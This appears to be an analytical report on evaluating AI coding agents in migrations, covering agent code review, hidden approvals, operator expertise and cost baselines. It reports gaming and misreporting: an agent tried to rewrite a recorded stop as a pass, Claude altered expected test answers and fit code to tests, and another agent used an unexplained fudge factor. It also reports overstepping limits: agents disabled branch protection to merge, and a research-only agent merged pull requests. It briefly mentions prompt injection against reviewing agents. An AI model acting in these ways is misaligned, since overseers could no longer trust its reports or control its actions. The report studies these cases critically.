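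The controls were weaker once work began. After each group of tasks, the agent in charge compared the files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change not declared in any task. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those. Most of the changes came from the authors' own requests or from outside programs such as file syncing, so carrying on may have done little harm. But the agent once tried to rewrite a recorded stop as a pass, so a log that it can edit is poor evidence that it followed the process. The operator should use ordinary software to run the check and keep the record.

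### Can agents review instead?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code review. People review code to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and he thinks agents can do all of this faster and at lower cost. He thinks having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up and so approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15% of their time on review, and he expects the benefit to shrink as agents catch more. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code that a named person must be accountable for.

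He is right that human review is a weaker safeguard than many people assume. Researchers at Microsoft, whom he cites, concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs" of the deeper, logical sort. Agents broke most of the migrations that had passed every fixed check in Hong and colleagues' benchmark. This is good evidence that agents can find faults, and few companies could afford to have people search that hard.

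But Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of his case for agents' ability rests on SWE-bench scores, which METR found to be a poor guide to what maintainers accept. The Microsoft finding also weakens his argument, because if the main benefit of review is that people learn the code, an agent that finds more bugs doesn't replace human reviewers. Monperrus suggests that agents could explain each change in writing, but the explanations help only if somebody reads and understands them.

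The first objection he answers is that an agent reviewing code may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make. He recommends using several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, and specialised ones for security. On Bun, Claude reviewed code that Claude had written. The 19 regressions don't prove this was a mistake, since human reviewers might have missed the same bugs.

Another objection is that someone could hide instructions in a change and trick the reviewing agent into approving it. Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this. A further objection is that agents lack a feel for a system's long-term design. He replies that teams should settle design in documents and dedicated meetings, since reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface faults. That seems reasonable for large decisions, but it wouldn't have caught the warnings in Cognition's example,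 where the design fault was a few lines long and no design document would have mentioned it.

Studies of agent review in use don't yet settle the question. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed with ones it hadn't. At any given moment, human-written pull requests were about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed them, while bot-written ones were 21.5% less likely. Copilot's review evidently didn't make maintainers ready to accept the bots' work, but perhaps that work was worse to begin with.

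### Approvals that nobody can trace

If agents can approve changes through a person's account, the record of a review may not show whether any person took part. Abdo and Brom cite a case of this from Manji's study *Who Approved This?* (2026). Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers.

From 3 October 2026, the company allowed a change into its main branch only if an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed. Excluding automatic updates to outside libraries, all 263 merges over the next two weeks met this rule. But 71 of them, or 27%, depended entirely on approvals that an agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. Of the 71 changes, 57 also showed signs of an agent's work.

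Manji had set the agents up to work this way. Sometimes an agent passed on Manji's decision and sometimes it made the decision itself, but Manji kept no record of which. It's therefore no longer possible to find out whether anyone looked at each of the 71 approved changes.

The same account gave agents control over the rule. Before 3 October, agents repeatedly switched enforcement off, merged a change and switched enforcement back on, in some cases under a recorded emergency procedure. In August, an agent instructed only to research and report merged two pull requests.

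The study shows that it can be impossible to confirm that a second person approved every change, even when GitHub's records appear to show it. But it covers one small company and doesn't show that the agents approved worse code than Manji would have. Monperrus and Manji would both give agents their own identities as part of the solution. Manji would also have the platform count only people's approvals on changes that need human judgement.

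Manji asked the two other engineers how they reviewed changes. One read much, but not all, of each change, used agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and then checked the agents' findings against real data. Both said their reviews had mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it. In one case, a new test that had passed in CI failed three of the five times an engineer ran it. These are only two people answering their own manager, but their experience suggests that a reviewer with an hour to spare should spend some of it running the software.

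### A review that counts as evidence

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know whether agents port code as well as people do, as judged by those who will maintain it. The steps below would also work for other kinds of code changes.

1. **Choose the reviewers.** Recruit at least two maintainers who know the project and had no part in the campaign. Have both judge some of the same changes, to see how often they disagree. METR divided the scikit-learn changes between its two reviewers, so it couldn't measure this directly. If the only people who know the software also ran the port, as Ines and Paul might have, say so and add an outside engineer.

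2. **Write down the standard.** Before anyone sees the results, the reviewers should agree which faults would block a merge and which they would let through with a comment.

3. **Build a fair control.** Draw a random sample of files from the original program and pay engineers to port them, using the same guide and tests as the agents. Compare these with the agents' versions of another random sample. Old changes are cheaper, but reviewers may recognise them. Give both groups the same chance to respond to comments. Include a few changes with known faults as well, to see what the reviewers miss. Pigott checks automatic graders in a similar way, with deliberately lazy and adversarial solutions.

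4. **Hide the source.** Remove names, agent markers and commit messages, mix the two groups, and ask the reviewers at the end to guess who wrote each change. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), programmers considered changes that had already passed CI. For code that reorganises existing code, 146 were less willing to accept an AI's version without further explanation than a person's, and 21 were more willing. They may have good reasons for this, but a study of the code should keep that suspicion out of the result.

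5. **Review enough changes.** If maintainers accept 70% of people's changes and 50% of agents', a study needs about 93 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 70% against 60%, it needs about 356. Files from one campaign tend to share the same faults, so the real numbers should be higher. A company that can afford only 20 of each can still learn a lot from the reviewers' comments, but it shouldn't publish a percentage as if it were precise.

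6. **Keep a record of every review.** It should include the exact version of the code, the decision and reasons, the time spent, what the reviewer read or ran, and anything they left to an agent. Record who made the decision separately from which account submitted it. If an approval has a condition, treat it as a request for changes until someone meets the condition. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure, and both were merged without the fix.

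## Measuring how much depended on people who knew the project

Suppose Ines steers the agents that port the ferry company's booking program. She leaves out a page the company is about to retire, tells the agents which file formats other systems depend on, notices a fare that looks right but isn't, and stops the agents after a day spent on a bad idea. The commit log will still show that agents wrote every line. Another company that wants to copy the project needs to know how the port would have gone without her.

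Ines knows how to program and how ferries work, but a company can hire other people who know these things. Her knowledge of this program is much harder to replace, so any measurement of what she contributed should separate it from her general skill.

### A maintainer who knew what could break

Apache SkyWalking is a nine-year-old open-source tool that companies use to monitor their software. In *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (March 2026), one of its maintainers described using agents to replace the engine that runs users' monitoring scripts. The maintainer reported that about 77,000 lines changed in 10 large pull requests over five weeks.

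The maintainer made the most important decisions before any agent wrote code. The agents could rebuild the engine's internals, but every setting, metric name and piece of script syntax had to stay the same because users had built dashboards and alerts on them. The maintainer also chose a design that already worked in another part of SkyWalking, and planned a test that ran more than 1,290 expressions through both the old and new engines.

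The agents still needed supervision. When Claude found something that conflicted with the plan, it tended to improvise instead of asking, so the maintainer regularly cancelled its work, revised the plan and started again. Claude also passed some tests with code that solved only the tested case. Another agent, Codex, caught Claude changing the expected answers in tests to match its own mistakes, so it didn't always take a person to notice a plausible wrong answer.

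The maintainer believes no AI could have planned the work without deep knowledge of SkyWalking. That is plausible for the compatibility rules, since most users' dashboards aren't in SkyWalking's repository. But nobody tried the project with a different operator. The account also has no count of the cancelled tasks, and it doesn't separate those that took knowledge of SkyWalking from those that took ordinary engineering judgement.

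### Thirty-three sessions on the wrong design

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) is a more detailed record of a cosmology project, in which Nguyen supervised Claude agents through 57 sessions over 12 working days. The agents wrote about 2,100 lines of code to predict how galaxies cluster, and checked the results against an established program called CLASS-PT.

The early sessions went well, but then six outputs were wrong by 8% to 86%. The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, and each change improved one output while making another worse. Its design assumed that a smoothing effect was the same in every direction. The effect in these outputs depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight, so no choice of coefficients could have worked.

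Nguyen first suggested in general terms that the design might be wrong and asked the agent to reconsider it. The agent defended the design and went back to working on its coefficients. Nguyen then named the missing physical effect and proposed a new design, which the agent built in one session, removing most of the error. The agent had already found the relevant part of CLASS-PT in its first survey of the code but hadn't recognized that it mattered.

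In the other dead end, two outputs were still off by 1 to 2%, so the agent searched for a correction factor that would shrink the errors. It settled on 0.27, and the code then passed every test. Nguyen asked what the number meant in the theory. It had no meaning there and would have given wrong predictions for a universe with slightly different properties. Nguyen rejected it and identified the correct formula, which took three lines of code.

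Nguyen classified 15 events by how much human help they took, and counted ten that the agent resolved alone, two that it resolved faster with a hint, and three that needed the physicist (the redesign, the rejection of 0.27 and the correct formula). A second pass through the development log, begun without the first set of labels, matched the first on the level of help for 12 of the 15 events.

The labels are less reliable than that suggests. The log recorded each fix but not who had proposed it, so Nguyen relied on memory and on the agent's review of its own session logs to assign them. The detailed table also marks 11 events as autonomous, including the agent's introduction of the 0.27. Ten out of fifteen is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the project the agent could have done alone, especially since one wrong design took up more than half of the sessions.

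Nguyen also sees selection bias in the record. The physicist stepped in only after several sessions without progress, so the record contains many of the agent's failures but no case in which Nguyen's intuition was wrong or slower than the agent's own approach. A fairer study would also judge the supervisor's ideas when the agent was doing well. The 33 sessions partly reflect how long Nguyen waited. A rule to ask for help after five to ten stalled sessions would have prompted a request at about session 30 instead of session 56.

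Nguyen mostly supplied physics, which another cosmologist might have supplied without having seen the code. The case is therefore better evidence that the work needed an expert in the subject than that it needed someone who knew the project.

### Eight scientific programs and the people who own them

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) collects eight projects, each described by the people who did it. The two lead authors work at OpenAI, which sells coding agents. They gathered the cases after the work was over, so failed projects are probably under-represented.

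In seven of the eight projects, people decided what would count as correct and judged whether the agents had achieved it. The exception was HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing data. After the opening prompt, agents cut its running time by 31% with essentially no human help and kept the output byte-identical. Knowing the project matters much less when the task is narrow and any mistake shows up immediately.

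Engineers ported bayesm, a statistics package, to Rust with less than five hours of their own time, often by just telling the agent to continue. They then had agents add two extensions, and both were wrong at first. One extension's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the program it imitated, but 11 of its 14 coefficients differed by more than the team's tolerance. During the port, the agents could compare each function with the original package, but the extensions depended on statistical choices that the reference outputs didn't determine.

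Expertise wasn't always enough. In early 2025 one of the contributors tried to move MHCflurry, a program used in cancer research, off an outdated software library. He ported one component in a week and gave up. The team succeeded in 2026 with newer models, and he now thinks the job was "practically impossible" before Claude Opus 4.5 or its equivalent. Much of the relevant expertise was available both times, so at least some of the improvement came from the better models.

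The contributors also had to work out who would own the results:

- For cyvcf2, which reads files of genetic variants, the maintainers received a small change and a large one, and merged the large one after people and agents had reviewed it.
- The author of FastQC, which checks the quality of sequencing data, didn't want a Rust version to replace the original. Philip Ewels, who had made one with agents, instead used them to bring the same threefold speed-up to the original.
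- STAR, which matches RNA sequences to a genome, no longer had active maintenance. Its Rust replacement went to a consortium called scverse so that support wouldn't depend on one person, and the team has invited STAR's author to advise.
- The bayesm team kept its version separate because it didn't want to leave the original author maintaining "totally foreign code".

Li and colleagues recommend talking to existing maintainers well before a rewrite is ready. The contributors who rewrote STAR advise, "don't build it if you aren't prepared to support and maintain it". Ewels doesn't think the field has worked out who will maintain all the new rewrites. An author's refusal, like the one over FastQC, can decide what happens to a rewrite without appearing anywhere in its code.

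### An operator without software training

The strongest evidence against the need for expert operators is a platform that a woman without software training built with agents. A healthcare practice uses it to handle notes, scheduling and payroll. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) used two interviews and six months of project records to reconstruct how she built it.

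She left the programming and most of the technical review to agents but kept control of what the software was for. She described each feature, approved the plan, tried the result on a private copy and decided whether to release it. She also decided which lessons the agents could add to their permanent rulebook. File permissions and the design of the system kept the agents away from real patients' data.

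This worked well for anything she could see on a screen. She couldn't see whether a backup would restore the data or whether an audit had run to the end, so she relied on automatic checks, and several of those failed:

- Backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running without reporting an error.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks didn't count against it.
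- A monitor mistook a long job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

She responded sensibly, for instance by breaking the software on purpose to see whether a test would detect the fault. When the researchers compared her checks with 84 items from outside security guidance, the checks covered 69. But a check may not work, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the platform is secure or meets the legal requirements.

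The case is good evidence that an operator doesn't need to be a programmer to produce software that people use. It is much weaker evidence about how much local expertise matters. She was building something new, so she couldn't break forgotten rules in an old program, and after six months she probably knew the project better than anyone.

### Keeping an intervention log

In all of these cases, researchers or participants had to work out afterwards what the people had contributed. It is better to record this during the campaign. Each time someone steps in, they should write down what the agents were doing, what they told the agents and why, and what they needed to know to say it. The log should include help that turned out to be wrong, and moments when the operator was tempted to step in but didn't. Otherwise it will have the same bias as Nguyen's.

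An entry shows that a person helped, but not that the help was necessary. To test whether it was, an evaluator can save a copy of the project just before each intervention and later restart the agents from that point without the person's help. Suppose an evaluator does this for the ferry port, and the restarted agents get only an automatic reminder every few hours to check their approach and continue.

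| What Ines did | What she contributed | Knowledge it needed | Restarts that did as well without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agents to carry on when they said they had finished, with 600 tests failing | Deciding when to stop | None | 5 of 5 |
| Made them store fares in whole cents | Noticing a wrong answer | Programming | 4 of 5 |
| Explained that infants travel free but count towards the ship's passenger limit | Knowing a constraint | The ferry trade | 2 of 5 |
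| Left out the timetable page, which closes in spring | Choosing the task | Local | 0 of 5 |
| Called off the search for an error in a report that the accountants already correct by hand | Deciding when to stop | Local | 1 of 5 |
| Kept the old ticket barcode, because one harbour's scanners can't read any other | Knowing a constraint | Local | 0 of 5 |

Half of the interventions needed local expertise, but some of those mattered more than others. Without Ines, the agents would have ported a page nobody will use and spent two more days on the report, at a total cost of about $2,000. They would also have switched the barcode to a more modern layout, which would have stopped passengers at one harbour from boarding. All 4,000 tests would still have passed, because the tests read the tickets with the new program.

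A company without someone like Ines could accept the extra $2,000 or hire someone from another ferry line who knows the rule about infants. The barcode is a more serious problem because nothing in the code or the tests would have warned anyone. So the evaluator can fairly say that the agents ported the program with help from an operator who knew at least one thing about this company that the project probably needed. It would be misleading to say that Ines made only six small interventions, or that the agents could have managed half of the project without local help.

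Five restarts are also a small sample. Agents that get the barcode right 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing five times in a row. The restarts that matter most should be repeated more times.

The log leaves out anything Ines didn't know, such as the rounding error behind the travel agency's discount. It also leaves out the knowledge she and Paul had already put into the tests over the years. Every restart benefits from those tests, so even the runs without Ines rely on some of her expertise.

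### Changing the operator

A more direct test is to repeat the work with someone else in charge. The closest published example is from the same area of cosmology. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes using Claude to write a program that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher, knew the general science but couldn't have written the program himself in any reasonable time.

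Within a few days, the main outputs were within 1% of an established program's. But for a while the agent tested its code under only one set of conditions, and it spent hours on bugs that "a cosmologist would spot instantly". The resulting program wasn't accurate enough everywhere for serious use. This suggests that a newcomer can make a lot of progress, though with more wasted time and a weaker result. The comparison with Nguyen's project isn't controlled, because Nguyen's agents were writing a different program.

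Data from everyday use also link success to the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Sessions led by novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. People's jobs mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software workers succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

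These figures may confuse cause and effect, because a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. A model judged both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person. The typical session also had only about four exchanges, and the ratings measured expertise in the task, not knowledge of a particular codebase.

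The ferry company could run a proper comparison on part of its program. It would choose ten modules and have three groups port each of them from separate copies:

1. Ines and Paul steer the agents as they normally would.
2. Two contractors steer them instead. They should be about as good at programming and at using agents as Ines and Paul, but new to this codebase. They can read everything in the repository but can't ask the maintainers anything.
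3. Nobody steers the agents after the opening prompt.

The model, harness and budget should be the same for all three. The contractors should write their own instructions for the agents, and also the opening prompt for the runs without an operator. If Ines wrote that prompt, she could easily include the barcode warning without noticing that it was local expertise. Someone outside the groups should then check every module with hidden tests, real bookings and the company's equipment.

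If the contractors do as well as the maintainers but the agents fail without an operator, the port needs a capable person, though not necessarily one who knows the program. If the contractors do worse, the company should check, for each failure, whether the missing fact was in the repository. It should also compare hours, since the contractors might reach the same result in twice the time. With only two people in each group, one unusually good contractor could hide the value of knowing the program, so the company should repeat the test with other people before relying on a small difference.

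### Can the expertise be written down?

The barcode rule fits in one sentence. If Ines had put it in a file that the agents read at the start, nobody would have had to step in. Sumner's porting guide served a similar purpose for Bun, and many projects now keep a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

Tests of these files have been disappointing. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance, and made the agents more expensive to run. Agents did significantly worse with files they had written themselves than with the developers' files.

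*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs. When agents nearly succeeded, they had usually made an engineering mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented. But the study had only 17 tasks and would have had just a 57% chance of detecting a 30-percentage-point improvement.

Both studies scored the agents with tests, but much local expertise concerns things that tests don't check. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Jinja, a tool for producing web pages, that passed all 171 checks but left out the required entry in the project's list of changes. When He and colleagues gave agents a set of rules drawn from each project, the agents followed the rules for contributors 32 to 45% more often, while the improvement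 in working code was too small to be sure of. So writing rules down does help, if someone measures whether the agents follow them.

It is harder to tell whether anyone can write down what experienced developers know without thinking about it. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore projects and summarise what it learned, but the summaries hardly helped. They then had agents practise by rewriting existing functions, comparing the results with the originals and recording their mistakes. With those notes, the share of new tasks that one model solved rose from 19.1% to 32.1%. GPT-5.5 improved from 16.0% to 42.8%, but a third model gained less than two percentage points.

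This is the best evidence so far that agents can recover some unwritten knowledge. In one of the failures that prompted the method, a function had to register with another part of the program, or other parts would silently use the wrong AI model. The agent did not detect that anything was missing, which is a good reason to deliver such notes automatically instead of waiting for the agent to ask. But practice can only reveal rules that affect how the code behaves, so it could not teach an agent about the scanners at a harbour.

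Notes also don't guarantee good judgement. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* reports a small trial on 21 bugs in Jenkins, a tool that builds and tests software. Claude fixed 57% of them from the bug report alone and 62% when the prompt described the fix and named the files to change. The developer who ran the trial recommends written records of design decisions, but didn't test whether they help. Nguyen's agent had a written rule against fudge factors from the first day, but still used 0.27 because it didn't recognise that number as a fudge factor.

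To show that written notes can replace a maintainer's help, the ferry company could add a fourth group to its comparison: new contractors who have Ines and Paul's notes. The maintainers should finish the notes before anyone chooses the modules, so that they can't simply write down the answers. The share of the maintainers' advantage that the notes provide is then

share = (W − N) / (M − N)

where M is the maintainers' success rate, N is the contractors' rate without notes, and W is the contractors' rate with them. If the maintainers port eight modules correctly, the first contractors four and the contractors with notes six, the notes provide half of the advantage. With only ten modules this is a rough estimate, because one more success or failure with the notes would change it to 75% or 25%.

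The company should also record how long the notes took to write, and give the contractors some problems that came up only after Ines and Paul had finished writing. A new tariff or a broken scanner would show whether the contractors had learned enough from the notes to handle something Ines and Paul hadn't thought to mention.

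## Working out what the job would have cost without AI

A company that says agents saved it $1 million can add up its model fees and engineers' hours, but it usually has to guess what the job would have cost without agents, because nobody did it that way. That second cost is the baseline, and a bad guess at it can distort the claim far more than any mistake in the model fees. Few reports are as open about this as *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), which describes significant time savings but states that it makes no comparison with other approaches.

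### Asana's five years and $6 million

Asana, which makes project-management software, wanted to move thousands of test files from Enzyme, an ageing tool for testing web interfaces, to a newer one, React Testing Library. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) says agents finished the job for about $12,000, compared with about $6 million under "the previous staffing plan".

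Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) describes a migration in which up to four agents worked at a time from a five-sentence prompt, each on its own part of the code. An engineer checked on them twice a day and reviewed every change. Asana reports spending $11,000 on the models and $1,000 on infrastructure, plus a week and a half of engineering time.

Asana could measure those costs, but the five years and the $6 million are estimates. For *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, Orosz asked Dan Ubilla, who leads Asana's developer productivity group, where the estimates came from. The five years was how long the job would probably have taken if engineers had migrated a few files whenever they had time. Nobody expected a team to work on it for five years, because Asana ranks its migrations as critical, important or opportunistic, and this one was opportunistic.

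Calendar time is a poor measure of effort on a job like this. HubSpot, which makes marketing software, migrated more than 76,000 tests from Enzyme between August 2022 and February 2025, almost entirely by hand, while its teams kept releasing new features. When one or two testing specialists joined a product team and worked only on the migration, they often got through three months' worth of tests in a few weeks without needing AI.

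Asana's team reached the $6 million by making a generous estimate of the hours needed to convert one file by hand and multiplying it by the roughly 3,000 remaining files. They added time for removing the last traces of Enzyme, then multiplied the total by an engineer's hourly cost. Asana calls this "back-of-the-napkin math" and says the figure also includes improving test coverage, repairing poor tests and cleaning up old infrastructure. OpenAI's account, published eleven days later, omits these qualifications.

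### Redoing the sum

Asana's estimate of $6 million for 3,000 files works out to $2,000 a file. An engineer who costs $300,000 a year, the figure Orosz attributes to OpenAI's calculation, costs about $150 an hour. At that rate, the estimate allows about 13 hours for each file.

Two other companies estimated the time needed for the same kind of migration. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, Covey-Brandt says Airbnb expected migrating about 3,500 files by hand to take 1.5 years of engineering time, which is about 3,000 hours, or 51 minutes a file. Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* estimates more than 10,000 hours for more than 15,000 tests. One batch that Slack examined had about 2,300 tests in 338 files. If that batch was typical, Slack's estimate works out to about 4.5 hours a file.

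The table applies each rate to Asana's 3,000 files. The cost of using agents should include Asana's own engineering time, which adds $9,000 (60 hours at $150 an hour) to the $12,000.

| Source of the estimate | Hours per file | Cost by hand | Cost with agents | Saving | Cost by hand ÷ cost with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asana | 13.3 | $6,000,000 | $21,000 | $5,979,000 | 286 |
| Slack | 4.5 | $2,025,000 | $21,000 | $2,004,000 | 96 |
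| Covey-Brandt (Airbnb) | 0.86 | $386,000 | $21,000 | $365,000 | 18 |

At Airbnb's rate, the claimed saving shrinks by 94%, but the agents still cost only about an eighteenth of what the job would have cost without AI. The remaining saving would disappear only if Asana had left out more than 2,400 hours of its engineers' time. So the conclusion that the agents were much cheaper holds, even though the $6 million figure is unreliable.

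Airbnb's rate may be too low for Asana. Asana had already migrated about a quarter of its files, partly by picking the easiest, so the remaining ones were probably harder than average. But Orosz thinks Asana's $6 million figure is probably too high, because it doesn't account for engineers getting faster with practice. HubSpot is the only one of the four companies that did nearly all the work by hand, but it didn't publish how many hours it took.

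### What would have happened instead

The cost of doing a job by hand is the right baseline only if someone would have done it by hand. Sumner thought rewriting Bun without AI would take a small team a full year. Three engineers at $300,000 each would cost $900,000, compared with $165,000 in tokens for the port. But he says a year without improvements for users was "not a realistic option". Without AI, Bun would have stayed in Zig, and the team would have tried to prevent memory bugs with stricter coding rules and smart pointers, which are wrappers that help track when to free memory.

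Compared with that plan, the port was an extra expense that bought a version of Bun with fewer memory bugs. It didn't save $900,000, because nobody was going to spend that money. The improvement may be worth more or less than $900,000 to Anthropic, whose own coding tool runs on Bun, but we can't tell which from three engineers' salaries.

Asana's case is in between. Its engineers would have spent many of the hours eventually, so some of the saving is real. But Asana had ranked the migration as nice to have, which suggests that it didn't think finishing early was worth the time it would take to do the work by hand. It saved the hours it would have spent over the next five years and got rid of Enzyme sooner.

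Without AI, the job might also have been done with older automation. Orosz writes that two engineers and AI took four months to move a huge collection of Uber's tests from version 4 of the testing framework JUnit to version 5. But the engineers' own account, Mishra and Vejju's *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* (2026), describes using OpenRewrite, a program that parses code and changes it according to fixed rules. The engineers tried generative AI for migrating several files at once, found it "unsuccessful", and used it only to debug failures.

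The OpenRewrite rules changed 1.25 million lines in more than 75,000 test classes. The engineers ran the rules, looked for common causes of failure, wrote more rules and ran them again. They left files on JUnit 4 if the rules couldn't handle them or the new tests failed. Anyone who claims that agents saved money on a migration like this should compare their cost with OpenRewrite's, because almost any method would be cheaper than editing 75,000 classes by hand.

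Rules work less well for Enzyme, because its replacement takes a different approach to testing. Slack found in 2024 that its rules converted 45% of the code in a sample of files. Claude 2.1 alone converted 40 to 60%, and the two together converted 80%. If rules could have done 45% of Asana's work, the baseline at Airbnb's rate would drop from $386,000 to about $212,000, plus the cost of writing the rules.

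The same people could also have used weaker AI. Airbnb finished its whole migration in six weeks with models from early 2025 or before. Six weeks of engineering time costs about $36,000 at the same rate, plus model fees that Airbnb hasn't published. Against this baseline, Asana's newer agents saved perhaps $15,000, plus whatever Airbnb paid for its models. This comparison estimates how much the latest models have added. For a company that has never automated a migration, the relevant baseline is whatever it does now.

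### Costs that go missing

Preparation is easy to forget if it happened years ago. Asana dates the start of its migration to 2022 (Orosz gives 2024) and mentions several projects that each took multiple engineer-years. Those projects produced test helpers, conventions and good examples, and Asana credits these with making a five-sentence prompt sufficient. Asana was right to ignore the money it had already spent on them when deciding how to finish the job, but another company starting without the helpers and examples would have to pay for them. At Airbnb, the main runs and the final manual repairs took only about two of the six weeks.

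Asana also tried more elaborate setups, including tracked tickets, a file of running notes, sub-agents and a much longer prompt, but almost all of them made things worse. Asana doesn't say whether the $12,000 includes these attempts. Airbnb retried its most difficult files 50 to 100 times each, and engineers still had to finish nearly 100 files themselves.

The review time at Asana looks low. Sixty hours over 3,000 files is 72 seconds a file, even if the engineer did nothing else. At five minutes a file, the review would have taken 250 hours and cost $37,500, bringing the total to about $50,000. That is still only about an eighth of the cost of doing the work by hand at Airbnb's rate, but more than twice the cost in the table.

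The cost of later repair is the hardest to estimate. A migrated test can pass but check less than the old one did, and nobody finds out until it misses a bug. Engineers may also know the new code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents did better on a first programming task than people who used chatbots, but understood their code much less. The agent users also did better at extending the code without an agent. That advantage reversed once the researchers adjusted for each person's performance on the first task, so it seems to have come from starting with more correct code.

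Work done by hand also needs review and repair, so a fair comparison includes that work for both methods, as well as any difference in the results. HubSpot kept migrating by hand after AI tools became available, partly because it wanted its teams to rethink how they tested and doubted it would be as happy with an AI's output.

### Hours for work that nobody would have done

Researchers can also ask a model how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code. The seven people in the study appeared to finish their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as an engineer without AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's, and usually too high. In eight pull requests checked from one staff member, about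 47% of the estimated hours were for work that the person wouldn't have done without AI.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a similar method on changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It asked three models to estimate how many hours each change would have taken without AI. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

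Another piece by METR (2026) shows why with an example. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The increase in value is between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it is 41%.

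The gap widens as AI gets faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculation gives 67% for the old work, 200% for the new work and 124% for value. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the hours it would once have taken. If its engineers choose their work sensibly, a company that asks how long its new output would have taken without AI will get the largest of the three figures.

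Self-reports show a similar pattern. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

The amount of code is no better as a measure of savings. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic model then gives an increase in a researcher's total output of

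8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, a version of the model that separates important from less important code gives about 2. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that some colleagues disagree with.

### Letting a coin decide

A randomised trial measures how long work takes without AI instead of relying on a guess. Developers list the tasks they plan to do, and a coin flip decides for each one whether they may use AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so the time spent on the tasks without AI shows roughly how long the others would have taken without it. Developers have to list the tasks before the coin flip because they might otherwise split the work into more pieces or pick different tasks when they have AI, and seem more productive than they were.

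*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which followed this design. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and many recorded their screens. When they could use AI, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

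Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would make the tasks nearly 40% faster.

The result is now out of date, since those models are far behind current agents. But the gap between what the developers felt and what happened is still a good reason to distrust a baseline that someone estimates after the work is over. Becker and colleagues also found that AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well. The baseline therefore depends on who would otherwise have done the job. Maintainers who could fix something in an hour have less to gain from an agent than newcomers who would need a day.

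Other trials had found gains. In one, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a small web server 56% faster, and field experiments found 26% more output. But *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that this research tested tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents that carry out whole tasks. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the wider literature and found 187 measures of productivity. A typical study uses five of them. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that no simple answer holds in every setting.

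### Developers who won't work without AI

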